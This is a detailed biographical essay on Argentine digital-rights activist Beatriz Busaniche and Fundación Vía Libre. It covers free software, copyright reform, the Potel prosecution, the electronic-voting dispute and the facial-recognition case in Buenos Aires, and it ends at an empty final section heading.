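# Beatriz Busaniche: from free-software activism to the presidency of Fundación Vía Libre

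## Who is Beatriz Busaniche, and how did a communication graduate enter the free-software movement?

Beatriz Busaniche is an Argentine communication scholar and an advocate of digital rights, which are human rights such as privacy, free expression and access to knowledge as they apply to digital technology. She leads Fundación Vía Libre ("free way"), a non-profit founded in Córdoba, Argentina, in 2000 to promote free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share. The foundation has since taken on digital rights as well. *Beatriz Busaniche*, an undated profile from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation that has published with Vía Libre, lists her as executive director. Her projects at Vía Libre include work on copyright, electoral technology, surveillance and artificial intelligence, and she also teaches at universities in Buenos Aires.

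Beatriz Busaniche has a degree in social communication from the Universidad Nacional de Rosario, a public university in the province of Santa Fe, according to an author note in her *Argentina Copyleft* (2010), a collection of essays on copyright. Neither the note nor the Böll profile gives the year of the degree or explains how she first encountered free software.

For *Comunidades de software libre en Argentina*, Zanotti (2014) interviewed members of the country's free-software user groups and found that many joined for practical reasons, such as wanting help with a program, and acquired political convictions later. Zanotti sorted them by commitment into adherents, who follow the mailing lists; participants, who attend meetings and help on projects; and militants, who lead groups, take public positions and produce material promoting free software. The interviews are anonymous and are not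 evidence about Busaniche, but they show that the most committed role involved a good deal of writing and persuading, which a communication graduate can do as well as a programmer, and perhaps better.

### Free software, copyleft and free culture

The American programmer Richard Stallman started the free-software movement in the 1980s, when companies were increasingly selling programs under licences that forbade copying and kept the workings secret. A program counts as free if its users have four freedoms, which programmers number from zero:

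- Freedom 0: to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and adapt it to one's own needs.
- Freedom 2: to distribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to improve the program and release the improvements, so that everyone benefits.

Freedoms 1 and 3 require the source code. Programmers write a program as text, and a compiler turns it into ones and zeros that a machine can execute but hardly anyone can read. If a company ships only the compiled version, buyers cannot check the program and will struggle to repair it.

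The definition of free software does not depend on price. English uses "free" for two ideas that Spanish separates into *libre* and *gratis*. Di Cosmo (2003) illustrated the difference with familiar programs in *Software libre*, a talk given in Cusco, Peru. Internet Explorer and Acrobat Reader cost nothing but were not free software, because users had no right to study or alter them. The Mozilla browser was both *libre* and *gratis*.

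The four freedoms let anyone change a program and pass it on, so a company can take the work of volunteers, improve it a little and sell the result without releasing the source code. A copyleft licence prevents this by permitting copying and changing on condition that whoever distributes the new version grants the same freedoms. The best-known example in software is the GNU General Public License, but copyleft can also apply to other works. *Argentina Copyleft* carries the instruction to copy it, and its licence allows anyone to distribute or modify the essays if they credit the authors and keep the same licence on derived works. A translator could not, therefore, put an ordinary copyright notice on an English version of the Spanish text. Some free-software licences, such as the BSD licence, do not include the copyleft condition.

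Free culture extends these ideas to texts, images, music and knowledge in general. Zanotti (2014), in *Software y cultura libre en la Argentina*, gives the example of Cultura.rwx, a magazine that Argentine artists and activists started in 2010. (The letters stand for read, write and execute, the file permissions in Linux.) Its contributors organised, discussed and refined one another's articles, as free-software developers do with code. One interviewee reasoned that if programmers could agree to build an operating system, artists could surely agree to make a magazine. Busaniche went further in September 2012, saying that all culture is shared and that industry had taught the public to see it as a packaged product. On that view, the word "free" in "free culture" is redundant, and restrictions on sharing need explaining.

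### Vía Libre's first years

Vía Libre grew out of GrULiC, the free-software user group of Córdoba, which dates from 1999. Such groups rely on mailing lists and "installfests", where experienced members help beginners install Linux on the computers they bring. Zanotti's *Reescribiendo tecnologías* (2011) reports that some of GrULiC's early members created the foundation in 2000. Zanotti's later article explains that they wanted a legal entity because it could manage money, deal with other institutions and take on bigger projects than a mailing list could.

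Salon's *The free-software tango* gives the best picture of the early foundation. Its reporter appears to have visited in July 2002, some months after Argentina's economy collapsed and the peso lost most of its value. The office was a converted storage space inside a parking garage, with a stuffed penguin, the Linux mascot, where a receptionist might have sat. Half a dozen people in heavy sweaters were working on various computers, including donated workstations. They were writing an accounting program, planning a university's move to free software and corresponding with officials about legislation.

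Daniel Polzella and Federico Heinz spoke for the group. Polzella, a co-founder, came from development economics. He had studied in Chile with the economist Manfred Max-Neef and had worked with the first Argentine organisation to promote microfinance, or small loans to poor entrepreneurs. Heinz was a programmer who had promoted free software since the mid-1990s. In Mozilla Data Collective's *Fundación Vía Libre*, the foundation describes free software as its original tool for spreading knowledge and for "sustainable development". Polzella's background helps to explain the quoted phrase, which he meant fairly literally. He believed that proprietary software concentrates power in the seller and cancels the user's rights, and that development that does this will not last. Heinz compared the proprietary model to the Eastern bloc and expected it to collapse for the same reason, but it has not.

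The largest project was the migration of the University of La Rioja, in a neighbouring province. Daniel Cohen, an administrator there, had become convinced of the merits of Linux at a talk about four years earlier and thought the university should at least teach it. The administration was persuaded only when it faced a deadline to renew its proprietary licences, which the devaluation had made almost impossible to pay for. The project then stalled because the university was absorbed in a dispute over the rector's proposal to close the journalism school. According to Heinz, the rector proposed this because the school's graduates ended up writing unfavourable articles about the university.

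Vía Libre planned to earn money by selling its accounting program, PAPO, and supporting the program's users, which would make the foundation less dependent on donors such as AVINA, a Swiss foundation. The name is a Spanish acronym for a program for the administration of small organisations. The developers built PAPO on GNU Enterprise, a free project that aimed to compete with the business-management systems of companies like SAP. John Lenton, a PAPO programmer, estimated that two thirds of the development time had gone into improving GNU Enterprise's code. He reckoned the alternative was to cut features or release a year or two later. Polzella admitted that the foundation was still far from supporting itself.

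Vía Libre's reputation abroad rested on a 2002 letter in which the Peruvian congressman Edgar Villanueva answered Microsoft's objections to his proposal that the state use free software. The letter circulated around the world. Salon reported that Villanueva had relied on Vía Libre's members to draft it, and repeated the common belief that the letter had worried Bill Gates enough to prompt a gift of $500,000 worth of computers, loaded with Microsoft products, to Peruvian schools.

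The Peruvian campaign also had its origins in an Argentine bill. In a 2010 interview with Zanotti, the president of Vía Libre (then Heinz) recalled drafting a free-software bill with a legislator in about 2000. The bill failed in Argentina, but a Peruvian congressman took it up and others followed. An English translation reached the University of Maastricht, which recommended it as a model for the European Union. The president was still amazed that twenty people aged about twenty-five had managed this with a donated computer with a broken video card. He was an interested party recalling events a decade later, though Salon's much earlier report supports the Peruvian part. Neither account gives Busaniche any role in the bill or the letter.

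### Should governments use free software?

The president's argument to Zanotti was about sovereignty. A state holds its citizens' records and acts on their behalf. If it does this with programs that only a private company may inspect or alter, it gives that company a power that citizens entrusted to the state. Open standards strengthen the argument because any developer can write a program to read a file whose format is publicly specified, so an archive does not become unreadable just because one supplier stops supporting the format.

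Polzella added an economic argument. Argentina had no important software companies and was a net importer, so money spent on licences left a country that capital flight had already ruined. Spending the same money on adapting and supporting free programs would pay local programmers. At a talk in Entre Ríos province, someone asked Heinz how the industry could survive without licences to sell. Heinz asked whether the questioner knew anybody who made a living by selling them. In Heinz's view, most software work outside the United States did not involve selling licences.

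Heinz distrusted the obvious argument for free software during the crisis, that it saved money. He told Salon that the crisis had drawn attention to free software "for entirely the wrong reasons". A licence is only part of the cost of a system, which also includes hardware, staff training and maintenance. The research company IDG had recently argued that, when all these costs were counted, Microsoft's servers were cheaper to operate than Linux ones. Heinz replied that these studies did not apply in Argentina, where hardware was expensive and skilled labour cheap. His objection is reasonable, because cheap labour favours systems that need more labour and fewer purchases, but he offered no Argentine figures to replace IDG's.

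Piracy also weakened the cost argument. The Business Software Alliance, an industry body, estimated that 62 per cent of the software in use in Argentina was unlicensed, and Salon's reporter thought the figure was probably too low. The country had amended its copyright statute, Law 11.723 of 1933, to protect programs only in November 1998. The authorities in Santa Fe raided several companies in September 2001, yet Polzella said that most businesses still did not pay and that the software companies did not press them very hard. Those companies had some reason to be patient, since every unlicensed copy meant more people were used to their products. A shopkeeper who already had a pirated copy of Windows saved nothing by moving to Linux. Polzella therefore suspected that the crisis was slowing the spread of free software, because in a richer country the sellers would chase payment and customers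 would notice the price.

La Rioja fits this explanation fairly well, because a public university with a contract to renew faced a price that the shopkeeper did not. The sovereignty argument would hold even if every licence were free of charge, and it is the stronger of the two for a government. But the right to inspect a program is of little use to a ministry that employs nobody able to do it, so the argument depends on the local expertise that Polzella hoped public spending would create.

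Legislators were slow to accept any of this. Vía Libre was advising several of them, and Alberto Conde, a senator in the province of Buenos Aires, had introduced a bill there. Heinz considered it a success that specialists and a few newspapers were discussing the subject at all. Supporters revived the national proposal several times, and by August 2010 it had become a bill on open formats and protocols in public administration.

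### Busaniche's job and the Latin American foundation

By September 2010 Busaniche had a job at Vía Libre that suited her communication degree. According to the note in *Argentina Copyleft*, she handled the foundation's institutional communication, coordinated campaigns and projects, and edited its publications. She was also a founding member of Wikimedia Argentina, the association that supports Wikipedia in the country. Her work at Vía Libre existed because the foundation had moved some distance from its user-group origins. Zanotti found its aims more political than those of GrULiC, and its activity by then included campaigns on electronic voting and international copyright rules, and a steady output of books.

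The note does not give the date she was hired, but she was working beside Heinz by November 2005, when activists launched Free Software Foundation Latin America in Rosario, the city where she had studied. It was a sister organisation to the Free Software Foundation, Stallman's group in the United States, and followed similar ones in Europe and India. The founding assembly on 23 November elected Heinz president, the Brazilian programmer Alexandre Oliva secretary and Busaniche treasurer. Zanotti lists her as first author of two Vía Libre books, one from 2007 on monopolies over life and knowledge and another from 2008 on monopolies over intangible goods.

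She held the post for at most a little over a year. In 2006 five of the council's seven members left: Busaniche, Heinz, Enrique Chaparro, Juan José Ciarlante and Mario Bonilla. Their reasons are unclear. Oliva stayed, and the organisation continued under revised rules, with a new role of observer for people in the free-software community who would advise the council without sitting on it. Busaniche and Stallman both became observers.

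## What did Busaniche do for free culture, and what is the argument about copyright?

The next organisation Busaniche helped to start after Free Software Foundation Latin America was Wikimedia Argentina, a non-profit association founded in Buenos Aires in 2007. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American body behind Wikipedia, recognised it as its local chapter. Patricio Lorente, who worked at the National University of La Plata, was its president until 2012.

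The sources do not describe what Busaniche did to set up Wikimedia Argentina. The author notes to *Argentina Copyleft* describe her as a regular contributor to the Spanish Wikipedia and to Wikimedia Commons, which stores images and recordings. Her clearest role at Wikimedia Argentina was executive director, a post she held from April 2011 to May 2012, according to Creative Commons' *Argentina*, an undated page about a local team she belonged to.

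### Creative Commons in Argentina

Wikipedia works only because its contributors agree in advance that strangers may copy and rewrite their text. Copyright law does not give that permission by default, and few authors could draft a sound permission themselves, so Creative Commons, an American organisation, publishes standard licences. The author keeps the copyright and chooses the conditions, which usually include credit. The author can also add a copyleft condition, "share alike", or forbid commercial use or altered versions.

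The licence of *Argentina Copyleft* would let a publisher sell a translation. *Runa Kuti*, a documentary about indigenous people in Buenos Aires, has a licence that lets viewers share the film but forbids selling or altering it. Strict advocates of free culture would not call the film free.

An organisation named Bienes Comunes ("common goods"), with the law professor Ariel Vercelli as legal lead, had produced the Argentine versions of these licences. Vía Libre and Wikimedia Argentina then replaced it as the local affiliates, with Busaniche and Lorente as public leads. The date is uncertain. Creative Commons thanks Lorente for leading from 2010, but its *A new CC team for Argentina* (2012) dates the new team's arrival to late 2011. The team's plan for 2012 describes workshops, interviews and a public discussion held during 2011, so the work had probably begun before the announced date. The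 team may have started informally in 2010 and been formally recognised a year later, which would fit both accounts, but this is a guess.

The team consisted mostly of volunteers and had no lawyer to handle the legal side of the licences, so it concentrated on recruiting artists, teachers and universities. It also planned a booklet of answers to common questions, because many people who used the licences misunderstood what they had permitted.

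Evelin Heidel, who ran a digitisation programme at the University of Buenos Aires, succeeded Lorente as Wikimedia Argentina's lead in 2012, while Busaniche stayed on for Vía Libre. Busaniche's role had ended by January 2021, when Creative Commons introduced Matías Butelman as head of an Argentine chapter formed in 2018. She may have stepped down when that chapter began.

### *Argentina Copyleft* and the law of 1933

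A licence helps only with works whose authors choose it. Everything else remains under the copyright statute, Law 11.723, and Busaniche edited *Argentina Copyleft* to argue for changing that law. Vía Libre and the Heinrich Böll Foundation published the book in September 2010, for Argentina's special presence at that year's Frankfurt Book Fair. In the first half, librarians, students and programmers describe what the law prevents them from doing. The second half covers groups that manage without copyright, including a software cooperative, a community radio station and a neighbourhood data network.

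In her chapter on the statute, Busaniche traces its severity to the Argentine constitution, which makes every author the "exclusive owner" of a work for a term set by law. The United States constitution has a similar clause, but it allows Congress to grant exclusive rights in order to promote science and the useful arts, while the Argentine clause states no purpose. If copyright exists to encourage new work, a legislator can ask whether a longer term will encourage any, but that question hardly arises if copyright is simply property.

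Busaniche thinks it is a mistake to compare copyright with property. A work is not a physical thing, the right to it expires, and an author who sells that right remains the author. She adds that nearly every other country has moved away from the idea, but she offers no survey as evidence.

Under the law in 2010, a writer could quote at most 1,000 words, or eight bars of music, and only for teaching. Copying a CD to a portable player without permission was a crime. No exception let libraries copy a decaying book, although a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization found library exceptions in 128 of the 149 countries it examined. Even after copyright expired, 70 years after the author's death, users had to pay a fee.

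In 2010, Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, ranked the law the sixth most restrictive in the world. The Office of the United States Trade Representative considered the same law satisfactory and complained only about enforcement. These verdicts are compatible because the federation was concerned with readers and listeners, while the trade office was concerned with American exporters.

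Her second chapter is about Congress's decision at the end of 2009 to extend rights in sound recordings from 50 to 70 years after publication. The singer Mercedes Sosa had died that October, and her first record, from 1961, was about to lose protection. Supporters of the bill warned of important recordings "falling" into the public domain. Busaniche replied that works are supposed to end up there, because the state grants a temporary monopoly so that the public will eventually have more to use. The extension also restored private rights over recordings that were already free. The critic Diego Fischerman pointed out that Universal had never issued most of Sosa's original albums on CD, so for 20 more years a company could decline to sell a record and stop anyone else from selling it.

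Orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find, are a harder problem. Busaniche cites an estimate that they make up 75 to 80 per cent of the books in libraries. An archive could digitise them and wait for complaints, but only a company as rich as Google can afford the lawsuits. Searching for each owner costs too much. The archive could also buy permission from a collecting society, which collects fees on behalf of authors or performers, but in her view this would send public money to organisations that lobby for longer copyright terms. She concludes that Congress has to change the law.

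### The Potel case

Few Argentines felt much need for change. Lila Pagola, an artist and university teacher, reports in the same collection that students often respond to an explanation of copyleft by saying they have always practised it, since everyone they know photocopies books and installs unlicensed programs. The prosecution of Horacio Potel, a philosophy teacher at the National University of Lanús, showed the risk of relying on the law not being enforced.

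Potel opened a website of Nietzsche's writings in Spanish on 22 December 1999. A search engine had found only 15 Spanish texts by or about Nietzsche on the web, and by his account the site doubled that number overnight. He added a site on Heidegger in 2000 and another on Derrida in 2001, all free to read. Potel told Busaniche that philosophy books reached Argentina in small numbers and at high prices, soon went out of print and were often missing from libraries. A teacher could either plan courses around what publishers chose to reprint or break the law.

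The law was against Potel. Heidegger died in 1976 and Derrida in 2004, so their works will remain in copyright until about 2046 and 2074. Law 11.723 had no exception for using whole texts in teaching or for copying without profit. The offence carried up to three years in prison. Because the state prosecutes it, Potel had no private opponent to settle with.

The French embassy and the Argentine Book Chamber, a publishers' association, had reported Potel in 2007. He learned of this only in 2009, when police knocked on his door at night to confirm his address and would not tell him why. The courts rejected his lawyer's request to annul the proceedings, as well as the appeals that followed, and placed an attachment of 40,000 pesos on his assets. Potel was waiting for a trial date when, late in 2009, the prosecutor unexpectedly opted for dismissal. Nobody could appeal because there was no private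 complainant. By then Vía Libre, the Pirate Party and bloggers in many countries had taken up his cause, and the Faculty of Philosophy and Letters at the University of Buenos Aires had condemned the prosecution.

Potel, the defendant, gave this account to an ally, and the Book Chamber had no chance to respond in the book. He also mentions no legal ground for the dismissal, so the outcome doesn't show that such sites were lawful. Busaniche's complaint is that when everybody breaks a law, the authorities can choose whom to punish. That complaint doesn't depend on Potel's account of the case.

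The changes Busaniche and Heidel call for in the epilogue include exceptions for libraries and teaching, freedom to make private copies, permission to digitise orphan works, and public ownership of publicly funded work. They would also allow non-profit distribution, which would have fully protected Potel's sites, even where a book was still on sale. They maintain that the whole list fits Argentina's treaties, but this is doubtful for non-profit distribution. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, permits exceptions for copying only where they do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation, and a free copy of a book on sale probably does. The librarians who contributed to the volume were more careful, proposing complete copies only for preservation or where a title was unavailable, and otherwise no more than 35 per cent of a book, for study or research.

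### From human rights to copyright reform

At the end of 2009 Busaniche began a master's degree in intellectual property at the Argentine branch of FLACSO, a Latin American graduate school of social sciences. In the preface to *Propiedad intelectual y derechos humanos* (Busaniche, 2016), she explains that she was an activist first and wanted the degree to do that job better. She also writes there that she started at Vía Libre some months after attending preparatory meetings in 2003 for the United Nations summit on the information society.

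The book grew out of her thesis, which Matías Raia shortened for publication. She was still finishing the degree in 2012 and cites web pages she consulted in February 2013, so she probably graduated in 2013 or later.

Her argument begins with Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948). Its first paragraph gives everyone the right to take part freely in cultural life, enjoy the arts and share in the benefits of science. Its second protects the "moral and material interests" that arise from the works people create. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), a binding treaty, repeats both rights. Argentina gave the two documents constitutional rank in 1994. Law 11.723, the country's copyright law, is an ordinary statute, so it should give way where it conflicts with them.

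A defender of strong copyright can accept all this and reply that copyright is in the documents too, so Busaniche examines how the authors' clause got there. The first drafts of the Declaration included only the right to take part in culture. The French delegate, René Cassin, wanted to add authors' rights, but the drafting commission refused by six votes to five, with five abstentions. A larger committee then accepted the clause by 18 votes to 13, with 10 abstentions. Latin American countries, including Argentina, supplied many of the votes because they had approved similar wording in Bogotá a few months earlier.

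The Covenant had much the same history. Its drafters first left out authors' rights, then restored them in 1957 by 39 votes to 9, with 24 abstentions. The rights to culture and science had passed with no votes against. Busaniche finds no sign that the delegates settled how to balance those rights with authors' rights in either case. The votes are some evidence of what the delegates meant, but they don't make the authors' clause any less binding.

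In 2005 the United Nations committee that supervises the Covenant, a body of 18 independent experts, said that the clause protects a human right of authors, which is distinct from intellectual property. The human right belongs to a person permanently, and companies cannot claim it. Copyright is a tool that states use to encourage creative work; it expires, and its owner can sell it. The committee took "moral interests" to mean that authors can claim credit for their work and object to changes that damage their reputation. It linked "material interests" to an adequate standard of living, and added that protection need not last for an author's whole life; a single payment, or exclusive rights for a limited period, might be enough.

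Busaniche combines this with the legal scholar Peter Yu's proposal to separate the parts of copyright that have a basis in human rights from those that do not. Credit, integrity and fair payment for the author have that basis. Rights held by companies and heirs do not, so the public's right to culture takes priority over them. This is the best idea in the book, because it avoids the stalemate in which both sides appeal to human rights. In the case of the Sosa recordings, it means that only the listener, and not the record company, has a human right at stake.

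The division between human rights and other rights is less helpful when the author is alive. If a novelist needs royalties to live on and a student cannot afford the novel, both have human rights at stake, and Busaniche accepts that giving human rights priority cannot resolve the conflict. The division is also hard to apply to performers. She places their rights, along with those of record producers, outside human rights, but a singer is a person, and a recorded performance is not obviously less of an artistic production than the song.

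Busaniche follows another legal scholar, Lea Shaver, in holding that copyright always restricts access to culture and therefore always needs justification, but she does not conclude that it should be abolished. She also does not think a few more exceptions would be enough, because TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets out owners' rights in detail and backs them with a disputes procedure, while its exceptions are vague and optional. A law that started from cultural rights would make access a main provision rather than an exception.

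Valentina Delich, who directed the master's programme, lists the main reforms in her foreword to Busaniche's book. Authors could sign away the right to exploit their work only for a limited time, collecting societies would lose their monopolies, and the law would encourage new ways to distribute culture.

Busaniche wants these reforms to comply with TRIPS, which limits the changes she can argue for. TRIPS incorporates the Berne Convention's minimum term of the author's life plus 50 years for most works. Argentina could shorten its own term by 20 years, but replacing copyright with single payments, as the committee's reasoning would allow, would break its trade commitments.

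Reviewers have praised the book. Delich, who is not a neutral judge, wrote that its open activism did not harm its scholarship. She most valued the point that the Covenant prescribes no single way to protect authors, which makes copyright one policy among several. Aguirre Moreno (2017), in *Propiedad Intelectual y Derechos Humanos*, a review for the journal *Chasqui*, praised the thorough history and the decision to end with a proposal for Argentine law. Neither reviewer tests the argument against the objection working artists are most likely to raise, which is about money.

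### Fair pay

Collecting societies exist because a musician cannot negotiate with every radio station that plays a song. Busaniche writes that these societies pressed for the 2009 extension, and she quotes the public argument of CAPIF, the record companies' chamber, that expiry was harming the rights of performers as well as producers. The point about performers is serious, because someone who made a record at 25 may well be alive 50 years later, when the payments stop. The United Nations committee itself ties authors' material interests to a decent standard of living.

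Busaniche answers that the money often goes elsewhere. She complains that the societies collect it without public oversight. She also quotes the musician Lito Nebbia, who said that the extension protected only the big record companies, since most of the albums were under contracts that left artists with no prospect of receiving what they were due. She and Heidel would let authors choose their society or manage their own rights, and would require the societies to show how they collect. They would also return out-of-catalogue works to the artists who had signed them away.

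Neither Busaniche nor the CAPIF statement she quotes gives figures for what Argentine performers earn from old recordings, so it is hard to tell how much a shorter term would cost them. Her proposals are also in tension, because the shorter term she defends for the public's sake would leave fewer years on the rights a singer recovers to a forgotten album, making them less valuable.

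## How did Busaniche come to lead Vía Libre, and how did the foundation's work widen?

While campaigning on copyright, Busaniche rose from running Vía Libre's communication to leading the foundation. In September 2010, the author notes to her collection still described Federico Heinz as "founder and president". In October 2016, a Notife news report on electoral reform, *Boleta Electrónica*, called her the foundation's *titular*, a loose Spanish term for the head of an organisation. The earliest clear uses of "president" are in two El Cronista articles from 2017. *Hubiese cambiado el resultado de las elecciones si se usaba el voto* is undated but was prompted by the August 2017 primaries, and *La política versus la ciencia* comes from the September 2017 issue of the magazine *Infotechnology*.

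Busaniche therefore became president between September 2010 and about August 2017. If *titular* meant president, she took the post before October 2016. No source gives the date or explains why Heinz gave up the post, and someone else may have held it between Heinz and Busaniche.

Sources have given her different titles since then. Universidad de Buenos Aires' *Equipo docente*, a list of law-faculty teachers written after October 2020, lists her as "director". She is "president" in Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*, from March 2024, and "executive director" in the undated Heinrich Böll Foundation profile. All three may be right, because one person can be both president and executive director.

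### What a president does

Argentina.gob.ar's *Estatuto tipo de fundación*, an official template for an Argentine foundation's statute, requires a governing board of at least three members, who serve as president, secretary and treasurer. The president represents the foundation, including in court, calls board meetings, signs the minutes with the secretary and authorises spending with the treasurer. These duties carry little personal power because the board decides by majority, and two thirds of its members can remove another member.

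The template lets the board delegate executive functions to one or more people, on or off the board, but does not create an office of executive director. An executive director is therefore someone to whom the board delegates daily work, such as managing projects, and she answers to the board even if she also chairs it. Board members cannot be paid for serving on the board, but the template does not specify whether a president could draw a salary for executive work.

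The template is for foundations in the city of Buenos Aires, and Vía Libre comes from Córdoba, so its statute may differ. Still, the arrangement would explain why the Böll profile, which is mostly about the projects Busaniche manages, uses one title while reporters covering a court hearing use the other.

### From free software to human rights

In its own account, published by Mozilla Data Collective, Vía Libre says that "over time" it took on economic, social and cultural rights as well as civil and political ones, because digital technology increasingly shaped the world in which people exercise them. The account gives no years. The Böll profile dates the foundation's work on human rights in digital settings to 2000, and the university's list does much the same. The foundation's account is more accurate, given the accounting program and the university migration of its first years.

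Vía Libre took up electronic voting in 2003 and was campaigning on copyright by the end of that decade. In Busaniche's 2010 collection, it still described itself as starting from the principles of free software, but it also mentioned defending citizens' freedom and rights as new technologies entered everyday life. In 2016 it taught an online course on the internet and human rights with Ártica, a cultural centre in Uruguay. The undated Böll profile also lists data protection and information security among its areas of work.

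Vía Libre had thus begun to widen its work while Heinz was president, and Busaniche had been part of that effort for years before she took over. The wider work also drew on the belief of free-software activists that people should be able to find out what a program does to them. This matters more when the program counts votes or picks out suspects than when it keeps accounts. But on electronic voting, Vía Libre went beyond the usual free-software remedy of publishing the source code.

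### Electronic voting

Busaniche told Notife that the foundation had followed electronic voting since Argentina's first trial, in the southern city of Ushuaia in 2003, and that its conclusion was "profoundly negative". Fundación Vía Libre's *Voto electrónico* (2016), a class from the course with Ártica, calls it a solution in search of a problem. The class distinguishes three basic kinds: voting over the internet, the electronic ballot box, and the *boleta única electrónica*, or single electronic ballot.

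The Argentine dispute was mainly about the single electronic ballot, which the company MSA had supplied to the province of Salta from 2009 and to the city of Buenos Aires in 2015. The voter chooses candidates on a machine, which prints the choice on a sheet of thermal paper and stores it in a radio-frequency chip inside the sheet. The voter then folds the sheet and puts it in a ballot box. When voting ends, a machine can count the ballots by reading the chips.

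In 2016, President Mauricio Macri's government proposed using this system nationwide. Pomares, Leiras and colleagues (2016), writing for the think tank CIPPEC, note that the bill would have amended five laws, covering the electoral code, the primaries and party finance.

The government had a real problem to solve, because Argentine parties printed their own ballot papers and elections regularly brought accusations that somebody had stolen a rival's ballots from the polling station. A machine that shows every candidate on one screen prevents such theft. Gerardo Scherlis, an official at the interior ministry, told El Cronista that the existing system was "exhausted". El Cronista's *Frigerio reclamó acortar debates y aprobar el voto electrónico para 2017* reports that the interior minister, Rogelio Frigerio, defended the bill before the Senate by arguing that the new ballot doubled trust because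 officials would count the votes by hand and by machine. He added that Congress was not choosing a particular device, since the national electoral court would first have to be satisfied that the device kept votes secret.

Busaniche's technical objection is that a voting system must keep each vote secret, record it without alteration and let people check the result, and that no computer system can guarantee all three. These requirements conflict. A bank can let customers check every transaction because it knows who made each one, but an election has to destroy the link between voter and vote, so nobody can recognise an altered vote. Busaniche also pointed out that a program with no visible flaws may have flaws that nobody has found. Sebastián Uchitel, who directed a computer-science institute at the University of Buenos Aires, likewise told El Cronista that nobody can write software without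 errors and that an error in an election is a vulnerability.

Her other objection would apply even to a program without errors. In 2009 Germany's constitutional court ruled against the country's voting machines because citizens without special technical knowledge could not check the process. Busaniche adopts that standard. She told El Cronista that a computer puts "a black box in the middle of the process", when as many people as possible should be able to help supervise it. Free software does not meet that standard either. Most voters cannot read source code, and those who can cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of them is running the code they read. When the code of Salta's machines leaked in August 2017, it took a programmer, a computer scientist and a forensic expert to confirm that it was genuine.

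Independent researchers had already found specific faults. In 2015, nine of them published a paper on the Buenos Aires system, in which most of the weaknesses were in the chip. One of the nine was Enrique Chaparro, who had sat with Busaniche on the council of Free Software Foundation Latin America. Alfredo Ortega, also one of the nine, found a way to use a phone to put several votes on one ballot in less than two hours of work. Another developer, Joaquín Sorianello, told MSA about a flaw that could have let someone send false results to the counting centre. The police searched his home, and he faced prosecution until a court found in 2016 that he had committed no crime.

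The deputy Pablo Tonelli gave the best answer to these findings in El Cronista. Officials would have to count the printed votes by hand at every polling table before passing the ballots through the machine. If the totals differed, the electoral authorities would open the box, which he said had not been necessary once in the latest elections. He thought the German ruling concerned fully electronic voting, not a ballot that a person can read. Busaniche called that distinction a rhetorical trick, but it matters because a hand count would expose both Ortega's extra votes and a false total, and a voter can check a printed name without any training. The electoral judge María Servini accepted the system for this reason in El Cronista's *Servini quiere boleta electrónica pero advierte sobre la implementación*, but wanted to introduce it gradually because some schools used as polling stations had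 no electricity.

The printed vote does not protect secrecy, however. The programmer Javier Smaldone, another of the nine, explained that a voter with a phone hidden in their clothes could read the chip and prove how they had voted to a party broker who trades food or welfare benefits for votes. Tonelli mentioned a metal strip that covers the chip once the voter folds the ballot, but a voter who wants to sell a vote can read the chip first. The compulsory hand count also weakens the government's claim that the system would be quicker. If people must count all the paper anyway, a printed ballot without a chip offers most of the benefits and avoids the risk to secrecy.

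Busaniche overstated parts of her case. She told El Cronista that mathematics had proved a suitable system impossible. But her reason, that undiscovered flaws may exist, shows only that nobody can be certain a system is safe. She told Notife that the United States was the only important country still voting electronically, although Brazil and India both did so nationwide. She also called the bill the gravest attack on Argentine democracy since military rule ended in 1983, which is hard to accept given the several army uprisings later that decade.

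The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill in October 2016, but it met more resistance in the Senate. Juan Carlos Romero questioned whether the vote would be secret and was astonished at how much power the deputies had delegated to the executive, a complaint Busaniche had also made. Omar Perotti and Juan Manuel Abal Medina proposed a single ballot without a chip. The Peronist bloc then held up the bill, and the government failed to get electronic voting in time for the 2017 elections, which the news site enREDando welcomed as a "small great victory". The senators' objections resembled Vía Libre's, but this does not show that the foundation persuaded them, since computer scientists had also campaigned publicly and the Peronists were the government's main opponents.

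By September 2017 Scherlis was conceding that the government might consider a single paper ballot instead. Congress adopted one in 2024, and Argentines first used it in a national election in October 2025.

### Facial recognition in Buenos Aires

The argument over inspection came up again in a dispute about policing. In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires introduced a system that compares faces on camera with a register of fugitives. That year police stopped Guillermo Ibarrola as he left a train station and accused him of a robbery hundreds of miles away, in a place he had never visited. The Star's *Reboot of Buenos Aires facial recognition plan fuels privacy fears* (2024) presents his case as an example of what campaigners feared.

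The Argentine Observatory of Information Rights (ODIA), not Vía Libre, took the city to court. It brought an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, according to the ruling of 7 September 2022 in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022).

The case soon came to concern data protection as well as mistaken arrests. In April 2022 the judge, Roberto Gallardo, suspended the system. According to El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA*, he had found that it gave access to the biometric data of millions of people the police were not looking for, including politicians, judges and journalists. Three months later the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and upheld the city's appeal against his order, as La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reports. The system nevertheless remained out of use.

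Vía Libre's clearest role in the case came in early 2024, when a court held a hearing on the conditions for switching the system back on. The foundation publicised the hearing beforehand, and Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court* relied on the foundation's account. Busaniche took part in the hearing as Vía Libre's president, though it is unclear whether the foundation was formally a party.

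The two sides disagreed about how to audit the software. One proposal was a black-box audit, in which testers feed in images and check the matches without examining how the program reaches them. Such a test can measure how often the system mistakes one person for another but cannot show who has been searching the database, which was the abuse Gallardo had identified. ODIA's president, Tomás Pomar, accepted that black-box tests were standard in the market but considered them inadequate for a critical state system. The city's security ministry suggested turning the system on and auditing it while it ran. According to Biometric Update, Busaniche told reporters that this attempt had failed because the system had to stay off until the city put the legally required controls in place.

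The system was still suspended at the end of 2025, but the suspension applied only to the capital. Brodersen's *Reconocimiento facial* (2025) reported that several provinces were adopting similar technology, and Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) describes mass surveillance in Argentina as expanding.

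## What does Busaniche do now, in teaching and in work on artificial intelligence?

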